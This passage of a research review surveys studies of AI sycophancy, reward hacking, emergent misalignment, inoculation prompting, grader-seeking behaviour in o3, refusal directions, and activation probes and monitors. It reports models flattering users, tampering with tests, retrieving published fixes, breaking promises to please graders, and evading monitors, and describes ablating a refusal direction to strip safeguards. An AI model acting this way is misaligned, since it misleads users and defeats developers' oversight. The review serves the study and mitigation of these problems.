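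Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the other group. The groups overlapped heavily. In a random pair with one person from each, the user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Users of the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they were less satisfied because they compared the people in their lives with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood.

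The team points out that small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. But the conversations were about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical approval is most likely to do harm, so an ordinary mix of conversations might have less effect. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the changes would grow, level off or fade.

There is less evidence about real behaviour. Cheng and colleagues asked people in the imagined dilemmas to write to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. However, the other person was imaginary, so apologising had no real consequences, and the researchers didn't follow people in the live chat to see whether they made peace with anyone.

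All the participants in the studies by Cheng, Ibrahim, and Naveed and Fain lived in the United States and joined through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For the live chat, Cheng and colleagues chose minor, ambiguous conflicts and turned away 881 of 1,713 volunteers because they couldn't recall a similar enough conflict. Someone who opens a chatbot straight after a serious argument might be easier to sway than these participants, or might be too angry for any reply to matter. The effects weren't limited to an obviously vulnerable group. Cheng and colleagues found them across personality types and levels of experience with AI, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' study they weren't concentrated among people with weak social ties.

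A friendly tone doesn't explain the results. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, the verdict had a large effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm style had no significant effect on either. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same instructions on tone. Training a model to be warm is different because it can change what the model tells people as well as how it sounds. Naveed and Fain can't rule out tone as the reason for their objective version's low ratings, because their instructions changed tone and agreement together. If tone was the reason, a developer could recover some of the lost ratings by having the model disagree more kindly.

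## Training experiments

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models gave some evidence that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, but the models' training differed in several ways. In a training experiment, researchers train copies of one model differently and compare the results, which gives better evidence about the cause. These experiments are expensive, so most use small open models or add a short round of fine-tuning to a finished one.

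### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025) took 1,617 real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer without changing the content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o. They then tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, using questions with known answers. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 under a new title.

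| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models made more errors even when the user stated no belief, so sycophancy explains only part of the increase. Errors rose by 6.8 points on plain questions and by 11 points on questions where the user stated a false belief. If the 6.8 points reflect a general loss of accuracy, about four of the 11 points come from siding with the user. The preprint's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and can only describe particular models or conditions.

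Any kind of fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, depending on the test. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except for Llama 8B on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who checked only ability and refusals would have missed the problem.

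Training these models to be warmer raised their error rates, although nobody had deliberately taught them wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to associate a warm tone with softened truths. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also raised error rates, though less consistently than training did.

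### What raters and grading instructions reward

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for pressure towards agreement in preference data, judge models' instructions, and the user information that products add to conversations. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Their automated grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

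Raters in the public dataset HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. The datasets differed most where agreement does harm. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

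This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that RLHF can push a model in either direction, depending on the raters' preferences. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these datasets. A model might also learn the wrong lesson from good data. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may learn that agreement itself is rewarded.

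For their training experiment, the team replaced human raters with a judge model. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for each. Although the request didn't mention sycophancy, the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team also prepared instructions that favoured the opposite of each value, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with each of the 40 sets.

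After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites and 37.9% for a model with a neutral judge. Models trained to show a value agreed inappropriately more often than those trained towards its opposite for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. The average gap was still growing, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

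The team had searched through 3,602 values for ones likely to have this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant grading instructions can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often they do so in practice.

Adding information about the user to the prompt had a larger effect, without any training. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7.0 points on average across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models seem to have been responding to the match between the profile and the user. When a long conversation about science and mathematics separated the profile from the question, the rise shrank to 2.4 points.

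The users were synthetic and the questions were designed to provoke agreement, so these figures don't predict rates in a real product with a memory feature. They are still a reason for developers to try leaving the profile out when a user needs a factual correction, which is easy to do.

### Teaching models to cheat, and stopping them

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes reward hacking by coding agents during training. The team trained the agents on bugs from real software projects and rewarded them for passing the projects' tests. It had deleted the later project history that contained the fixes and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but the agents still found shortcuts. The team then added a judge model to screen out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and a monitor to check each agent's actions for cheating.

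| Tasks passed on three versions of SWE-bench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With cheating | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Without cheating | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total, which is the sum of the other two rows, fell by almost eight points while honest successes rose by 20. Anyone who saw only the total would think the safeguards had made the agent worse. The published comparison combines both safeguards, so it can't show how much each contributed.

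*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar problem with another model. Instead of fixing a bug themselves, some agents downloaded the newest version of the program to copy the repair, or looked up the public record of how someone had fixed it. The developers removed later changes from each project's history and added training data meant to discourage cheating. They also used a "hack agent" to search the training tasks for remaining loopholes before other agents could exploit them.

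Training a model to cheat can be surprisingly hard. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI describes using reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. The researchers tried many variations, but the models learned to cheat very slowly unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Some of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts that had bugs but passed a weak test.

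EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When the prompt didn't mention exploits, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

Other Qwen models learned to hack more easily. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three small models on the arithmetic game from Quan and colleagues' collection, in which a model can cheat by tampering with the check. It then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. The model cheated differently on HumanEval than in the game, so it had learned something more general than a single trick.

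The results may differ because the Countdown-Code models were first fine-tuned on example answers. This made them cheat more, and reinforcement learning then increased the cheating further. Qwen 3 began EleutherAI's reinforcement learning without that fine-tuning, so it may have found too few exploits for the training to strengthen.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

If cheating on one task makes a model cheat on others, it might also encourage worse behaviour. In 2024, Denison and colleagues studied whether sycophancy could lead to reward tampering. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

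In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues connected this effect to reward hacking when they found that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved more widely. Ordinary RLHF afterwards only partly fixed the problem. The model still misbehaved in some contexts, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

MacDiarmid and colleagues also studied a remedy called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction during training that permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes it afterwards. For example, the instruction might tell a coding agent that it may pass the tests in any way it likes. The developer hopes the model will learn to cheat only when it has permission, and won't treat breaking rules as part of its character. Anthropic has used the method in training its commercial models.

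Dubiński and colleagues tested this remedy and two others: mixing harmless examples into the bad data and training on harmless examples afterwards. All three could make a model look safe on the usual questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The researchers then changed the questions or instructions to resemble the bad training data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

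Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced larger effects. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. The same prompt raised GPT-4.1's rate from at most 2.1% to 31.2%. Even after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, the models could still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task.

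Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness. The original instruction brought the bad behaviour back, and so did harmless instructions in a similar form and some instructions that meant the opposite. If a developer trains a model with instructions that allow cheating, telling the released model not to cheat might therefore bring the cheating back.

The effect was weaker when the models trained on answers they had written themselves, or on answers that included reasoning. Both conditions are closer to how Anthropic probably uses the method, since a model in reinforcement learning produces its own attempts and usually reasons before answering. But all the team's own experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, so it is uncertain how large the problem is after reinforcement learning.

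It also varies between models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) closely repeated an experiment in which Qwen3-32B had learned to tell obvious lies. Only 3 of 721 valid answers (0.42%) were misaligned, which matches the low rate Dubiński and colleagues had reported for the same model and data.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested, at an earlier stage of training, whether it is safer to use a made-up word in the instruction, since users would never type it by accident. Every related cue still made the models more misaligned. Ordinary English synonyms for the made-up word often had this effect too, as did an instruction that negated it, although the results varied a lot between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that comparing the model's internal states predicts which prompts will be strong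 triggers better than comparing the prompts' wording.

Inoculation prompting is still useful, because it often removes misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and reduces it on triggering ones. But developers need to test an inoculated model on prompts that resemble those it was trained on, which for a coding agent means ordinary coding work.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can score well in training because it does what its developers want or because it has worked out what the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same as long as the two agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty,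 and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then favours the behaviour it believes the grader rewards more than the other copy does, the model's beliefs about the grader are influencing its behaviour.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise that as a test. In one case, a model chose what users wanted because it predicted graders would reward this.

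The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| How often o3 broke its promise | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
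|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise almost as often without any documents as it did after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, so it already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. The documents about honesty changed its behaviour far more than the others. That is a little encouraging, because the model could still keep its promise. It is also a reason to distrust good behaviour in tests, since the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

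The pattern extended beyond promises to programming style. Højmark and colleagues ran 14 coding tests in which the grader's style preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, and the model sided increasingly with the grader as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, its choices changed much less. Someone reading the model's reasoning would have missed some of this behavior, because the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42%.

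The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model, and versions of it that others had trained to reward hack. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the trained versions. This suggests that learning to reward hack can make a model more sensitive to the grader in general.

The result on o3 doesn't hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, using published versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and didn't find the effect. This was a one-person course project, but Olmo's training is thoroughly documented, so others can look for the reason. The amount and variety of the reinforcement learning are sensible places to start.

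### Why training spreads some habits

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait can be anything a model does in some of its attempts, such as looking up a fix or thinking about the grader. Researchers can use the framework to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and so test explanations they have mostly argued about in words.

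A simple version of this pressure comes from the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues used, which multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(βr), where r is the reward. A trait then changes according to

new share = old share × (average multiplier with the trait / average multiplier overall).

A trait becomes more common when attempts that show it get a higher average multiplier than the rest, whether or not the trait caused the success. We can estimate the size of this effect from the Qwen team's data on its coding agents, using a reward of 1 for passing the tests, a reward of 0 for failing, and β = 1.

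| Behaviour | Share of runs | Runs that passed | Share after one round of idealised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | 4.8% |
| Tampering with the test program | 8.3% | 41.5% | 7.0% |

Retrieving solutions would become more common, and tampering with the test program would become rarer. The average multiplier for retrieval is 0.723e + 0.277 ≈ 2.24, compared with 2.03 for all runs. Retrieval's share of runs would therefore grow by only 10% in one round, but the growth would compound over many rounds if the advantage lasted.

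The averages don't show differences between tasks, though. An agent may tamper with the test program mainly when it's stuck on a hard task, which would explain the low pass rate. Many training methods compare attempts at the same task, so tampering could still become more common if it works better than honest attempts on those hard tasks.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. One possible reason is that finding out what the grader rewards can work on many kinds of task, while a narrow trick works on few. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 training steps equally between two kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 500 steps of reinforcement. With 100 kinds, the same trick gets ten. A strategy that works on every kind gets all 1,000 in both cases.

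In the toy model, reward-seeking could prevail even if it started out very rare, provided the training was varied enough. The variety needed, plotted against the starting frequency of reward-seeking on logarithmic scales, was roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency could be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

This is awkward for developers, because adding more kinds of task is a standard way to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks. But honest work also succeeds on many tasks, so variety alone can't favour reward-seeking if both earn the same reward. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders make mistakes that a model can exploit, so better grading should matter more as training becomes broader.

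### From experimental models to released ones

Released models go through safety training that the o3 versions lacked, and this might keep them from learning to cheat. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests one form of protection, character training, which tries to give a model stable values. The researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b and two character-trained versions of it for passing coding tests that the models could cheat on. Character training didn't prevent the models from learning to reward hack on ImpossibleBench, which the researchers had kept out of the training. However, the model is small, and a large developer would use far more safety training.

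The direction of an effect seems to carry over between models better than its size. Warmth training increased errors in all five models that Ibrahim and colleagues tried, including GPT-4o, which millions of people were using at the time. User profiles increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, but the size of the increase varied too much to predict one model's from another's. For reward-seeking, even the direction is uncertain, because the effect failed to reproduce on Olmo.

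The evidence from Qwen and MiMo is closest to real products in how the cheating arose. Their developers found agents cheating in training meant to improve them, without having planted a loophole or asked for exploits. This makes reward hacking a practical problem for developers, but it does not establish whether the cheating will spread to lying or sabotage. Developers would need to test each model for that before and after the training that rewarded the cheating.

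## Evidence from inside the models

Training experiments can show that a change in training makes a model flatter or cheat more, but not what changed inside the model. To study that, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen, and at each layer it represents every fragment of text as a list of several thousand of these numbers.

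### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Researchers collect examples with and without a behaviour and look for a direction along which the two groups differ. The most common method subtracts one average from the other:

w = average state with the behaviour − average state without it.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, and sycophantic replies averaged (4, 1) while other replies averaged (1, 1). The direction w is the difference between these averages, (3, 0). To score a new state, the probe multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in w and adds the results. A state of (3, 5) scores 9, which is above 7.5, the midpoint between the two groups' average scores, so the probe classifies it as sycophantic.

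Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour. While the model is writing, researchers add a multiple of w to its state, or subtract one, and check whether the replies change. They can also remove the part of the state that lies along w.

A probe that separates two groups of examples perfectly may have found nothing, because each state contains so many numbers. A state in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, and a flat boundary can normally split that many examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Testing the probe on new examples exposes this error, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects the intended property. If all the sycophantic examples came from upset users, a probe could pass the test by detecting emotional language.

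### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used these methods to test whether agreement and praise depend on the same direction. In their prompts, the user proposed an answer to a simple arithmetic or factual question, such as 18 − 12 = 5. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. They then compared sycophantic agreement (repeating the user's wrong claim), genuine agreement (repeating a right one) and praise of the user.

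In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

Steering also affected the behaviours separately. The table gives average changes across all layers, including those where steering did little.

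| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour (points) | Largest change in another behaviour (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Sycophantic agreement in this data is always false and genuine agreement always true, so the probe might only be detecting falsehood. But in that case, steering should also have made the models contradict users who were right, and genuine agreement barely changed. In the praise experiment, the researchers didn't distinguish deserved from undeserved praise, so they found a direction for praise in general, which would often not be sycophantic under Li and colleagues' rule.

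The separation was less clear in more natural conversations. On SYCON Bench, steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times it changed position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

These results support Ye and colleagues' decision to classify agreement and praise separately, though Vennemeyer also co-wrote that classification. They also explain how earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single direction. A direction calculated from mixed examples overlaps with several behaviours, so adjusting it can change them all at once. A model may still accept users' errors after a developer reduces its flattery.

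### Three proposed modes of agreement

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide agreement into three modes: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. The names come from human psychology, and the researchers don't claim that a model has these motives. They tested Gemma-2-9B in 948 situations involving social pressure, each time with a system prompt that gave it either a persona matching one of the three modes or a neutral one.

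Probes identified the persona perfectly from layer 14 onwards, the earliest layer the team examined. A judge model that read the replies chose the right condition out of five only 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised 72% of the approval-seeking replies but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones.

Jain and colleagues conclude that similar replies can come from different internal processes. However, the system prompt differed between the personas and also affects the model's internal state, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting which prompt the model had received. Without personas, when only the situation suggested a mode, probes at layer 18 were still 96.7% accurate. But the situations were worded differently, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may be detecting patterns in that text. The study is good evidence that the model retains information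 about the kind of pressure it is under, but weaker evidence that it has three ways of being sycophantic.

The team also added and removed the directions it had found. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards approval-seeking and 86% of the shift towards warmth, but only 40% of the shift towards conflict avoidance. Removing the directions from a run with a persona had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. A direction can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour even if the model doesn't need it, so removing it may not stop the behaviour.

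The three modes also shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in smaller components. This is compatible with Vennemeyer and colleagues' results, since all three are ways of accommodating the user and none corresponds exactly to agreement or praise.

### The refusal direction

Research on jailbreaks has concentrated on what happens inside a model when it refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified one direction in a model's internal activations that seemed to control refusal. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed the direction, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Since anyone with a copy of the weights can make this change, trained refusals offer little protection in a downloadable model.

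Later work has complicated this result. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds ranged from declining to help with a crime to replying that a question was incomplete. The directions for these kinds differed considerably, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them had much the same effect. Strong steering made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones, so it didn't help the model tell the two apart. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. For instance, some directions made the model emphasise that it wasn't human, and others that a request was illegal.

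When Joad and colleagues removed a direction calculated from a mixture of all eleven kinds, 69.5 to 87.1% of refusals to harmful requests disappeared, depending on the model. This suggests that the kinds share a large component. The effect of removing only the general safety direction is less clear. The paper's text describes a collapse in safety refusals, but one of its tables shows that only 1.8 to 14.1% of refusals to a mixed set of harmful requests disappeared.

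*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, summarises two further findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They also found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

The "competing objectives" explanation would predict that pattern for role-play or persuasion. If ciphers and rare languages work through mismatched generalisation, they might instead weaken the harmfulness signal itself, though this is still a prediction. If it is right, a probe for harmfulness could catch many role-play attacks that get past the model's refusals, but would be less useful against ciphers and rare languages.

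*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that an ordinary multiple-choice format can suppress refusal in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and measured how closely the models' states aligned with the refusal direction. A model that has to answer with a single letter may answer a question it would refuse if asked to explain, so a high score on such a test doesn't mean that its safeguards would fail in conversation.

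### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking can leave traces in the reward model, which gives the score, as well as in the model that exploits it. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) looked for these traces in reward models using sparse autoencoders. These networks represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, which makes the activations easier to interpret. The researchers identified features that differed between normal reasoning steps and steps that exploited the reward model, then adjusted the scores to remove their influence.

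Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used models' internal activations to detect reward hacking. They fine-tuned copies of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary examples, reward-hacking examples or a mixture. They trained a monitor on activations from the copies that saw only one kind of example, then tested it on the copies that saw a mixture. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, the monitor's F1 score for the mixtures ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. (F1 reaches 1 only if a monitor catches every hack and raises no false alarms.) However, the monitor had learned to tell which copy produced an activation, rather than whether a particular answer was a hack.

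The difference became important when Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, applied the monitor to agents. The agents worked in a text game with added loopholes, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. These are the results for Qwen:

| Share of fine-tuning examples that showed reward hacking | Average hack signal (0 to 1) | Steps on which the agent used a loophole |
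|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.89 | 45.0% |
| 100% | 0.97 | 1.9% |

The copy with the strongest signal rarely used a loophole, while the copy trained on an even mixture used one on almost half its steps. The signal was a useful but imprecise warning about the next step. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk would have caught 68% of the exploits. But only 2.5% of all steps were exploits, so roughly 11 of every 12 flags would have been false alarms.

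Wilhelm and Kao argue that a monitor should also consider the situation and how uncertain the model is about its next word. This helped predict bad actions in general, but for exploits, adding uncertainty improved one of their three accuracy measures and worsened the other two.

A probe may also detect an action the model has already chosen rather than what led to it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) avoids this by showing the same finished solutions to a model at different points in its training. The probes track how the model represents whether a solution is correct, what score it would get and how it might exploit the test. Because the solutions stay the same, any change in the probe readings must come from the model.

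### Steering models away from cheating

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent reward hacking as well as detect it. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, in sessions of up to 120 turns. To find a direction for cheating, they compared passages where the model planned a hack with passages where it explicitly declined one. Both usually occur when the model is about to act, so the comparison helps separate cheating from reaching a decision.

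One of their methods, called capping, intervenes only when the signal along that direction exceeds a limit. If the limit is 2, a state that measures 5 drops to 2 and a state that measures 1 stays the same. Ordinary steering that subtracts 3 from every state would also lower the second one, to −2, and might disturb sound reasoning.

Without intervention, the model cheated on 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the normal ones. With the best steering method, it cheated on none of the impossible tasks and solved 82% of the normal ones. Capping cut cheating to 3% or less with no significant loss of ability, and written instructions against reward hacking cut it to 2%. Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less reliable in very long sessions or when other prompts contradict them, which would be the main reason to use steering instead.

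Steering can also have unintended effects on behaviour. When the team steered the model towards cheating while it wrote short stories, the main characters lied more often. Steering away from cheating made them more honest, but by less. In an early forum report, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, steering Qwen3.6-27B towards the idea that a script rather than a person would check its answer made it more Machiavellian and more inclined to violent actions. The researchers aren't sure how to interpret this.

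A probe direction that predicts cheating may be useless for preventing it. In *emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, a forum post about the small model Gemma-2-2B, suppressing the direction that predicted cheating did not reduce it, but steering along a direction for calm and confidence moved the cheating rate between 4% and 44%. Developers therefore have to test separately whether a probe can detect cheating and whether it can be used to control it.

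Using a probe's score as a training target is also risky, because the score becomes another proxy. Meek and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn activations that evade a monitor, and they used their own probes only after training.

Most of these studies use open-weight models, many with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because outsiders can't read the activations of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Developers can read their own models' activations, and some already do. Anthropic's newer safety classifiers use internal signals, and Meek and colleagues cite Google's work on probes that detect misuse of Gemini. Results from one model don't necessarily apply to another. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the hacking signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning but late in Qwen's, so a monitor that checked only the beginning would miss much of the signal in Qwen.

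## Studies of real conversations and agent sessions

To measure how often a model flatters people or cheats in ordinary use, researchers need records of what users asked and what the model did. Benchmarks can't show this because researchers choose the prompts. The records come from three main sources, each with its own gaps.

| Record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Company logs | Other companies' users, what people did after the conversation, and usually any way for outsiders to check the results |
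| Public datasets | People who don't share their conversations, most private and commercial work, and often the newest models |
| User reports | Failures that nobody noticed or bothered to report, and all the sessions in which nothing went wrong |

### Sycophancy in requests for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts from a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. A classifier picked out the roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

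By this measure, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophancy. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some, Claude agreed that the other person in a conflict was wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user asked it to.

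Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. Anthropic thinks this helps explain the high rate in conversations about relationships, where users pushed back 21% of the time, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. But if pushback adds nine points to the rate of sycophancy, six more cases of pushback in every 100 conversations would add only about half a point. Unless pushback has a much larger effect when the topic is relationships, most of the difference in sycophancy must come from something else, such as the one-sided accounts people give of a quarrel.

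The comparison also doesn't show that pushback caused the sycophancy. Conversations with pushback tend to be longer, which gives the model more chances to respond sycophantically, and people who object may differ from those who don't. Scripted tests that vary only the user's objection are better evidence that pressure changes the answer.

Anthropic used what it had learned to train two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified common forms of pushback, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and created synthetic relationship scenarios based on them. Claude gave two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave.

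Anthropic stress-tested its new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. The new model continued each conversation partway through, as if it had written Claude's earlier replies itself. This is a hard test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and both new models also did better on guidance overall. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back, while Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

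Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much the new training data contributed. Many other things changed between the models, and it had nothing to compare against, such as a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without that data. The choice of conversations may also exaggerate the improvement. If some were chosen because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, the test would make Opus 4.6 look worse than it is. Claude models graded both the training answers and the test, so the new models may have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that Claude recognises.

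### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand, but the post doesn't give the grader's error rates. Those rates could change the results considerably. A grader's sensitivity is the share of sycophantic conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of the other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

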